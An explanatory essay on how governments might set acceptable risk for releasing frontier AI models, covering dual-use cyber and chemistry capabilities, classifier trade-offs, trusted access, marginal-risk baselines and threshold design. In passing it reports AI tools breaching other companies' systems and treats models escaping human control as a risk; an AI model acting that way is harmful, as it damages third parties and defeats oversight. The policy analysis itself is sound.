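# How Governments Could Set the Balance Between Dangerous Capability and Beneficial Use in Frontier AI

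## What a government would be deciding

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its developer, the company that trains it, decides whether to offer it to everyone, to selected partners or to nobody. Frontier models help people write software and do research, but some of the same abilities could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a toxin. For years developers largely decided for themselves how much of that danger to accept. During 2026 the US government began to influence which models were released and to whom, which raises the question of whether a government could set the acceptable level of danger in advance, by a rule.

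Software flaws show why this is hard. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes flaws found by the company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

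Maintainers have since repaired all of these flaws, which they could do only because somebody had found them. An attacker with the same model would go through much the same steps as a defender: read the code, notice the mistake, work out what triggers it, and build a trial attack to check. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a repair. If the developer makes the model refuse all such work, the flaws remain for whoever finds them by other means. If the developer allows all of it, attackers can use the model too. Settings in between stop some repairs as well as some attacks, so no setting removes the harm while keeping all the benefit.

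### The terms of the trade-off

An ability is dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop pharmaceuticals and might help terrorists develop toxins. Developers cannot rely on the model to separate the two uses. Scale AI worked with US government testers to build a test of 600 ambiguous chemistry questions, and tried it on about 30 frontier models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale's researchers expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer when the risk was low and the benefit high. They found no such pattern, and models mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dual use. At least in chemistry, then, somebody has to decide how to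 balance risk against benefit and build that balance into the model.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The comparison matters because a textbook would also help a novice who knows no chemistry a good deal. *Our First Year*, an account of the British government's testing institute by two of its leaders, Ilott and Leung, describes studies similar to randomised trials, in which novices or computer science undergraduates use AI and staff measure whether it helps them with potentially harmful tasks.

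Marginal risk extends the same comparison from one person to society. It is the risk a model adds to what already exists without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) built a framework around this idea and concluded that the research of the time could not establish how much risk openly available models added beyond older technologies. Most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

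Even with good data, people can disagree about how to apply the concept. Koessler and colleagues want the increase measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also point out that someone has to define the baseline. If developers may include their rivals' expected models in it, each can justify acting recklessly by arguing that the others will too, and no single release appears to add much risk.

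Safeguards are measures that make a model harder to misuse. They include trained refusals, monitoring, limits on access, and safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer applies safeguards. There is always some, partly because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Safeguards also block some harmless requests, by mistake or as a precaution, and these are called false positives.

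Blocking attackers can conflict with serving defenders. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to look for flaws in a program, and ten of them mean to attack it while the rest mean to defend it. A classifier that stops nine attackers in ten, and wrongly stops one defender in twenty, lets one attacker through and turns away about 50 defenders. A stricter setting might catch the last attacker but turn away 200 defenders. Whether the stricter setting is worth it depends on what the attacker could have done and what the defenders would have fixed, neither of which the classifier's error rates measure.

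All of this assumes the developer runs the model on computers it controls. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can weaken its safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. For these reasons, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models (2023)* argues for a more thorough risk assessment before such a release, including how people might alter the model to misuse it.

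### Four things a government could fix

A government could decide which abilities a released model may have, which uses its safeguards must block, who gets access, and when.

A limit on abilities is the hardest tool to evade, because a jailbreak cannot bring out an ability that the model lacks. It is also the bluntest, because it takes the ability away from defenders too and may remove many other abilities. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, a rule against models that can break into software could also ban models that are very good at programming.

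Rules about uses leave the ability in the model and add safeguards to block harmful requests. The safeguards are meant to allow ordinary programming but refuse a request for a working attack on somebody's network. They sometimes block legitimate requests, and jailbreaks can get around them. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide what to allow when honest and hostile requests look alike for most of the task.

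Access rules filter by user instead of by request. Under arrangements known as trusted access, vetted users get abilities that safeguards withhold from everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, but not to the general public. In October it announced three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, with fewer blocks for those who qualify. Such arrangements preserve much of the benefit for defenders, provided that those who need access can pass the vetting and that nobody who has it misuses it or loses control of it.

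A government would also be deciding on timing. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted defenders to start work first. Delaying release helps only if people use the time to make repairs, and it helps less if a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

These choices depend on one another. A government that is strict about who gets access can be more relaxed about what those people do. Once an open-weight model is released, the developer cannot block a use or turn a user away, so most of the choices no longer apply. For such a model, a government can usefully decide only whether the model may have the ability and how long the public must wait for it.

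### Deciding in advance or case by case

A government can set any of these limits by a general rule, written before a model exists, or it can judge each model as it arrives. The withdrawal of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026 was a case-by-case decision. Aviation uses general rules. Koessler and colleagues cite the US standard that the probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A manufacturer can look up that figure before it starts designing an aircraft, and its competitors have to meet the same one.

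Setting a limit beforehand makes decisions more predictable and treatment more equal. It also helps at the moment of release, when the developer has already spent the money, customers are waiting, and a competitor may be about to launch something similar. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that argument harder to sustain. Officials under pressure from industry, or worried about a foreign rival, are probably susceptible to the same reasoning. Ilott and Leung similarly argue that to respond quickly and together to rising risks, governments would need to have agreed beforehand which harms concern them and which methods of detecting those harms are valid.

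The pressure remains, though. Koessler and colleagues concede that a fixed limit gives companies more reason to produce low risk estimates, so the dispute can shift from whether the risk is acceptable to whether it exists.

Predictability also requires that people can read the rule. In August 2026 the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking capabilities, part of the review that Executive Order 14409 set up. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official who announced this gave no immediate details of the metrics. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published the testing framework in September. A developer whose staff had discussed the tests with officials could plan around them, but a newcomer could not, and outsiders could not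 tell whether officials were treating developers alike.

A government that decides early risks writing a rule that is wrong from the start or soon out of date. A limit that is too strict holds back useful work for little gain in safety, and one that is too loose makes a harmful release look officially approved. The bigger worry may be that the rule goes out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available; by October it was offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified. A legislature that had written a rule around the spring's models would have had to review it by autumn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, recommends that policymakers be able to revise both the value of a threshold and what it measures, whether that is estimated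 risk, capability or the computing power used in training.

Some arrangements are mixed, with the limit fixed early and the consequence left open. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for instance, that crossing a limit could oblige the developer to notify a regulator, who might then have the power to veto the release. This leaves room for judgement in cases nobody foresaw, but it also exposes the decision to some of the pressure that fixing the consequence in advance would avoid.

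### Why the choice does not simply fall to developers

Releasing a frontier AI model means deciding, at least implicitly, how much risk is acceptable, and developers currently make most of those decisions. A developer collects the revenue from a release, but most of the harm falls on other people, such as a hospital that loses its records. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. For example, Rozen reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed, days before the White House finalised its tests, that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Those companies presumably had no part in deciding how much risk to run.

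Developers do bear some of the losses, through lawsuits and damaged reputations. But a lawsuit can take no more than a company has, and a catastrophe could do more damage than that. Koessler and colleagues also list, as one consideration in a release decision, whether a competitor is likely to release a similar model soon, which pushes developers to hurry.

Self-interest can also lead a developer to exaggerate danger. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the project "very much a PR play", and a successful one. Declaring a product too powerful for general sale also advertises it. So a government cannot correct for the developer's bias by assuming that the true risk is always higher than reported. It needs evidence that someone other than the developer can check, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based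 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for.

Some of the questions are not technical, such as how much it is worth paying to prevent one death, and how cautious a society should be when nobody can reliably quantify the danger. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with their own limits, but regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define them.

Developers know their models best, which is the strongest reason for leaving the decision to them. They built the models, can see how customers use them, and have more people able to test them than most governments do. Under government control, a regulator who understands the models less well could easily block something harmless and miss something dangerous. But a risk estimate also depends on who might attack, with what capacity, and where society is vulnerable, and Koessler and colleagues point out that governments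 hold intelligence on these questions. And knowing the size of a risk doesn't give a company the right to impose it on others. Under the motto "trust but verify," Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should build on the industry's expertise and include independent ways to check its safety claims.

### Who does the checking

Two government bodies do much of this work. The American one is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 had been renamed CAISSI. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nextgov's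 *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the center had renegotiated agreements with those three developers to test their models before release.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political interference with its findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

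Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after launch. Ilott and Leung stress that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. Its access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute.

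Testing alone does not stop a release. A government that wants to apply a limit has several institutional forms to choose from, here in rough order from the least compulsion to the most:

- a voluntary agreement between a developer and a government testing body
- a frontier safety framework, the developer's own published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards
- a disclosure law, under which developers must publish such policies
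- binding rules on which uses developers must block and whom they may serve
- an emergency order to restrict or withdraw a particular model
- a licence, without which a developer may not release a model at all

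## Weighing harm against benefit

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the conflict between stopping misuse and preserving legitimate use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and proposes a way to work out whether a restriction does more good than harm.

Anderljung and Hazell's calculation multiplies two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of the harm that a restriction removes divided by the share of the benefit it removes. (Their prose inverts this second ratio, but their equation uses the form given here.) The product is the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost, so a restriction is worthwhile when the product exceeds 1. If a model does ten times as much good as harm, its value ratio is 0.1. A filter that stops 60% of the misuse and 3% of the legitimate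 use has a targetedness ratio of 20. The product is 2, so the filter is worthwhile even though the model is mostly beneficial.

Narrow restrictions sacrifice less benefit because they affect fewer legitimate users. Restrictions on capabilities tend to be broad because a developer usually can't tell what a user will do with an answer, whereas police investigating a crime can see what somebody did. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think the case for restricting a capability is strongest when later measures are inadequate, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted narrowly.

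Anderljung and Hazell see a case for blocking some outputs when AI can be used to design toxins. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that penalised toxic molecules and made it reward them instead. Within a few hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed over 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defending a population against such chemicals is hard, and punishment comes too late. But a developer who ran the program on its own computers could block outputs above a certain toxicity and let researchers working on antidotes apply for an exception. Fraudulent emails tailored to one victim are harder to block because a filter cannot easily distinguish them from marketing, so Anderljung and Hazell would rather have the developer log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them.

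### Choosing a classifier setting

Here is the same calculation for a safety classifier, with invented numbers. A model receives 10 million cybersecurity requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Setting A blocks 2% of the harmless requests and 90% of the harmful ones, while setting B blocks 10% of the harmless requests and 99% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
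|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 199,980 | 900 | 100 |
| Setting B | 999,900 | 990 | 10 |
| Change from A to B | +799,920 | +90 | −90 |

Moving to B stops 90 more harmful requests but blocks 799,920 more harmless ones, or about 8,900 for each harmful one. The move is therefore worthwhile only if missing one harmful request does more harm than blocking about 8,900 harmless ones.

B should be compared with A rather than with having no classifier at all. Compared with no classifier, B blocks only about 1,010 harmless requests for each harmful one. That ratio is much lower than the ratio for moving from A to B, mostly because it includes the first 900 harmful requests, which A already stops while blocking about 222 harmless ones for each. If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking 3,000 harmless ones, B is better than nothing and A is better than B. A government that asks a developer only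 whether its classifier does more good than harm would approve either.

Whether a missed harmful request costs that much depends on how often such requests lead to a successful attack. Suppose a wrongly blocked request wastes a dollar's worth of a programmer's time and a successful attack costs $10 million. If one missed request in 1,000 leads to a successful attack, the average missed request costs $10,000 and B is just worthwhile. If one in 10,000 does, the average is $1,000 and the government should prefer A by a wide margin.

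Targeting the restriction more precisely can also change the answer. Suppose vetted users, none of them attackers, make nine-tenths of the harmless requests that B would newly block, and the developer exempts them. B would then block about 890 additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Vetting costs money, but Anderljung and Hazell argue that large potential harms justify a higher fixed cost for a well-targeted restriction.

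### Highest net value or a fixed ceiling

A government choosing between ways of releasing a model can put the same reasoning into one line:

Net value = benefit − (added probability of harm × severity of harm)

The formula measures both the benefit and the added probability of harm against what would happen without the release. It therefore leaves out attacks that would succeed anyway and help that defenders could get elsewhere. The second half of the formula is an expected harm, which is also how *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI, defines risk. *CENTRY* stresses that this risk depends on the conditions of deployment as well as on the model. The government should therefore apply the formula separately to each access option.

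One decision rule is to choose the option with the highest net value. Another is to refuse any option whose added risk exceeds a fixed ceiling, whatever its benefits. The two rules often agree, but not always. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model could contribute to a cyberattack costing $500 billion, and that the government has set a ceiling of 0.5 percentage points on the added probability of such an attack.

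| Option | Benefit | Added probability | Expected harm | Net value | Under the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | $20 billion | 2% | $10 billion | $10 billion | No |
| Trusted access only | $4 billion | 0.2% | $1 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Under the net-value rule, general release is the best option. The ceiling rules it out, so the best remaining option is trusted access, which has an expected value $7 billion lower.

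A government might give up $7 billion because it doubts the 2% estimate. General release stops being the better option once the true probability passes 3.4%, and nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a percentage point or two. Or it may think that one loss of $500 billion is worse than 500 losses of $1 billion, because insurers and emergency services can cope with the smaller ones; Koessler and colleagues discuss stricter limits for larger accidents. It might also care who gains and who loses. The formula lets a dollar gained by a software company cancel out a dollar lost by a hospital's patients, but many people don't consider the two equal.

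Some people hold the ceiling view firmly about the worst outcomes. Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, told 80,000 Hours that she would expect the world in general to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner is not worth a "whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilisation.

A ceiling used alone permits pointless risks. An option that adds 0.4 percentage points to the probability of harm and $500 million of benefit passes, although its expected harm is $2 billion. Safety engineers deal with this by combining the rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". Nothing justifies a risk above an upper limit, and no further action is necessary below a lower limit. Between the two, whoever runs the system must reduce the risk as far as is practicable.

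Koessler and colleagues would count benefits when a government decides how high the ceiling should be, but not when the ceiling is applied to a particular model. Otherwise a developer could win an exemption by describing large benefits, and the ceiling would turn back into the net-value rule.

### What makes the sum hard

Expected harm is easy to calculate, but the numbers that go into it are hard to estimate. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, an added probability of one in 1,000 gives an expected harm of $1 billion, while one in 100,000 gives $10 million. Two competent people could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened, and their disagreement would outweigh everything else in the calculation. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such cases and to harms that nobody can quantify.

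They mention an alternative called robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. The planner tests each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on one estimate. In the example above, suppose both probabilities are ten times higher than expected. General release then has a net value of minus $80 billion and trusted access minus $6 billion. If both are ten times lower, general release is worth $19 billion and trusted access $3.9 billion. A cautious government might choose trusted access on these figures even without a ceiling. But Ziosi and colleagues say such techniques remain largely untested for frontier AI.

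Benefits are hard to count for a different reason. They are spread over many people, each of whom loses little when a safeguard gets in the way. People rarely write to a regulator because a repair took an extra twenty minutes, but a hospital losing its records makes the news. Officials who worry about blame will probably give too little weight to the delays and too much to the lost records. Some benefits also reach people who never use the model. Anderljung and Hazell point out that society becomes less able to scrutinise frontier models if academics lose access to them. But preventing misuse has side benefits too. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in filters, which would make email much less useful to everyone.

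In cybersecurity, the same model helps both attackers and defenders, though not necessarily at the same speed. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides attacks and defences into steps and assesses how AI affects each before predicting which side gains more. The steps matter because an attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender who finds the same flaw has to write a fix, test it, and get every affected organisation to install it. A model that helps everyone find flaws faster could therefore favour attackers for some months and defenders after that. Anderljung and Hazell raise the possibility that defenders would eventually become invulnerable, if it is possible to write code without flaws. Whether a government concludes that the benefits outweigh the harm can therefore depend on whether it counts the effects over one year or ten.

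That gives a reason to wait, but waiting also loses some of the benefit. Suppose that delaying the general release in the example by three months would lose $5 billion. The delay is worthwhile only if repairs made in that time cut the expected harm by more than $5 billion, which means lowering the probability of the attack from 2% to below 1%. Giving defenders early access would make the delay more worthwhile, because it preserves some of the benefit during the wait and speeds up the repairs.

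### Jones's model of growth and catastrophe

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) formally models how much risk of catastrophe a society would accept in return for faster growth. The model, by Stanford economist Charles Jones, concerns the most extreme harm, human extinction, and covers AI as a whole rather than a single release.

In the simplest version, advanced AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a fixed chance that the AI kills everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. If people survive those years, the danger is over and they keep their higher consumption for good.

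The solution depends on how much people value staying alive. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. If the AI has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone, running it for another year carries an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The gain is 10%, so the AI is worth running. But as people grow richer they value their lives more, and they should stop running it when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the chance is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should never switch the AI on.

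How soon society reaches the stopping point depends on risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before that value reaches ten. This takes 40 years, and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. At a risk aversion of 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. At 3, society stops after about two and a half years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

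Jones describes the annual dangers of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". A richer version of the model avoids them by treating the danger from adopting AI as a single, immediate risk of extinction and calculating the largest risk worth taking. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. It also allows for AI halving the death rate, and includes the limiting case in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. The results are as follows.

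| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little in the lower two rows because, when risk aversion is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, and people who are already fairly rich are not far below it. The benefit of longer lives isn't subject to that limit, and it is in the same units as the risk, since both concern the chance of being alive. A person with a risk aversion of 2 who would refuse a 5% risk for growth alone would accept one of nearly 30% if success also doubled life expectancy to 200 years.

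Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. When Jones discounts the future less, the risk worth accepting for infinite consumption at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives.

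These numbers should not go into a regulation, and Jones says the aim is not an exact answer. The model leaves out spending on safety, which could lower the risk, and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. A later forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, examined pauses, and an August 2025 correction reports that the best policy includes a pause under some assumptions. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse and would want lower limits.

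In the model, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how risk-averse people are, a judgement that no test of an AI system can supply. Raising risk aversion from about 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk from 35% to 4.9%, with every fact about AI held constant. Jones observes that people with low consumption have more to gain from growth and would accept larger gambles than rich people would. A risk ceiling that suits a comfortable American may therefore look far too cautious to somebody in a poor country, who would bear the same risk of extinction but has no say in the American rule.

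It also models the choice between using AI and not using it. A government deciding whether to allow one release rarely has that choice, because most of the growth and danger from other models will remain even if it refuses.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Regulators and developers therefore tend to ask about marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is generally sensible, partly because marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk. Testers can compare a model with others even if nobody knows the absolute chance of a catastrophe. Focusing on marginal risk also saves effort. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and recommends only light measures for those well below the frontier.

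It is difficult to decide what a model's risk should be compared with. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one applies.

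With a post-AI baseline, every release can raise the level of risk against which the next is judged. A government might approve any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If five developers each release four models in a year, all 20 can pass and together add up to two percentage points, four times the ceiling in the earlier example. If the rule instead allows each model to be 10% more dangerous than the last, 20 releases can multiply the risk by almost seven. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth of this kind. The danger is greatest with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw if the total risk turns out to be too high. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that developers can easily evade a limit on each step by taking smaller steps.

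European transport regulators have a similar rule. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a new system must be globally at least as good as the existing state of the art. A new railway signalling system therefore must not add risk compared with the one it replaces, whereas the marginal-risk test for AI usually allows a small increase each time. Old AI models also often stay in use alongside new ones, and attackers can combine them.

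Williams and colleagues accept that withholding a harmful capability can achieve nothing if a rival's model already offers it, but only under certain conditions. A terrorist, for example, would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. The argument is weaker still for accidents, since the number of people who get dangerous medical advice grows with the number using models that give it. And if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both instead of one roughly doubles the chance that at least one will escape.

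Developers who compare themselves with rivals, as several of their frameworks allow, may also misjudge those rivals. They may overestimate a rival's abilities because of an exaggerated press release, or not know about its confidential safeguards. Even if developers had perfect information, the least careful company would set the standard for everyone else.

Williams and colleagues use asbestos to illustrate the moral problem with considering only marginal risk. A worker spends a career in five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. A government that judged each mine by its marginal risk alone would therefore have found nothing to regulate, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

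### Keeping count of the total

The simplest remedy is to specify which baseline applies and keep it fixed. Chen and Alaga ask developers to state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, to be more open about what contributes to the risk, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Researchers have begun to use a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each part of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert reviewers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company, then estimates the risk if all the attackers make full use of AI. The difference between the two estimates is the contribution of AI as a whole. It keeps growing as models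 improve because the baseline always excludes language models.

Subtracting the risk that would exist without AI does not work for every harm. An AI system escaping human control has no counterpart without AI, so there is nothing to subtract. A baseline from 2023 will also get harder to reconstruct as people who have never worked with AI become rare. And a fixed baseline doesn't show whether blocking a particular model would help. If ten models already give attackers the same ability, an eleventh will score badly against 2023 even though blocking it might achieve almost nothing.

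A government probably needs both the recent baseline, to see what one release would change, and the fixed one, to see whether the total has become too high. If it has, the government should act on all the models that contribute, including those it approved earlier. Williams and colleagues think a gradual build-up is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total, which a single developer cannot do.

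A government could also set a yearly budget for the total risk. *CENTRY* proposes limits on the risk that each component of an AI system may contribute, and a government could extend the idea to developers. With a budget of 0.5 percentage points a year, five releases at 0.1 points each would use it up, and a sixth would have to wait or come with better safeguards. Somebody would have to divide the budget among developers, and doing so first come, first served would reward haste, which a safety rule should avoid. Developers could also be allowed to add more risk if they reduce it elsewhere, for instance by repairing widely used software before a release. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar established principle, under which a new risk may be acceptable if equal or greater reductions offset it. They caution, however, that researchers have barely examined whether the usual ways of adding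 up different risks work for frontier AI.

Another proposal, from *marginal risk is bs*, is to cap the rate at which risk may rise. That would at least stop developers from dividing a big step into many small ones, but risk could still reach any level eventually. A cap on the rate would only delay this, so a limit on total risk would still be needed. The rule has to be stricter for open-weight models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that a developer should never use its earlier open-weight release to justify its next one.

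## Ways of writing a limit in advance

A yearly budget of 0.5 percentage points of added risk is easy to write down, but no test can measure how much of that budget a new model uses. A government can instead limit something that testers can measure and that usually rises with the danger, but the easiest quantities to measure tend to track the danger least well.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by allowing an added chance of at most 1 in 1,000 per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent. A compute threshold limits how much computation is used to train a model. Compute is a rough guide to capability, which is in turn a rough guide to the risk the government cares about. Governments can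 also set a standard for how well safeguards must work, or sort models into hazard tiers that each carry their own safeguards.

### Compute thresholds

A limit on training compute can apply earlier than any other, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts. Outsiders can also check the figure fairly easily. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force set one at 10²⁶. Both were designed to give developers of models above the threshold extra duties, such as reporting test results or serious incidents, but not to bar release.

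Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, describes how small models with harmful abilities escape attention while large harmless ones take up testers' time. The drug-discovery program that listed 40,000 toxins ran on a 2015 laptop, so no compute threshold aimed at frontier models would have caught it. Training methods also improve, so the same compute produces more capability each year.

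For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a filter for choosing which models to examine. Most experts seem to agree. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that compute alone should not determine whether a model is too risky averaged 1.20. Using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny had less support, averaging 0.68, and private-sector respondents leaned slightly against it.

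### Capability thresholds

Developers still mostly use capability thresholds, as Ziosi and colleagues reported in 2026. The cheapest way to check whether a model has reached one is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Red teams, groups of experts who try to get dangerous help out of the model, cost more but learn more. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who don't.

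Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose thresholds of this type in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. A model crosses their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. It crosses one of their cyber thresholds if it can help create novel or highly sophisticated cyberattacks.

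The limit then depends on how "substantially" is interpreted. Raman and colleagues take it to mean more than merely detectable, but two honest evaluators could still look at the same uplift study and disagree about whether the model had exceeded the limit. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of "meaningful uplift", a common phrase that captures the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

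Even a precise capability threshold covers only the model, not the attackers or society's defences. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly considered whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. A threshold can also be too loose, because a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and a user with better tools or more patience may get it to do more.

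Some governments may want to bar a capability altogether. Schuett and colleagues call such a limit a red line, meaning that the capability is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. Their respondents favoured having both red lines and ordinary capability thresholds, at which a developer adds safeguards and carries on.

The Frontier Model Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds. The developer lists outcomes it will not accept, writes out scenarios in which a model could bring them about, and tests whether its model could "uniquely" enable one. This ties the test to an actual harm. But a model hardly enables something uniquely if a rival's model would do just as well, so the test again depends on the moving baseline.

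### The argument over risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are the right limit in principle. They apply to the harm itself, so they don't restrict a model merely for being large or capable. They also let a government measure very different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths. Officials who set capability thresholds for hacking and biology separately may unknowingly accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that careful risk estimates would reveal this mismatch even without a risk threshold. But a risk threshold also obliges somebody to act on an estimate that might otherwise be ignored. And it leaves developers free to choose their safeguards, so a better one can replace an old one without a change in the law.

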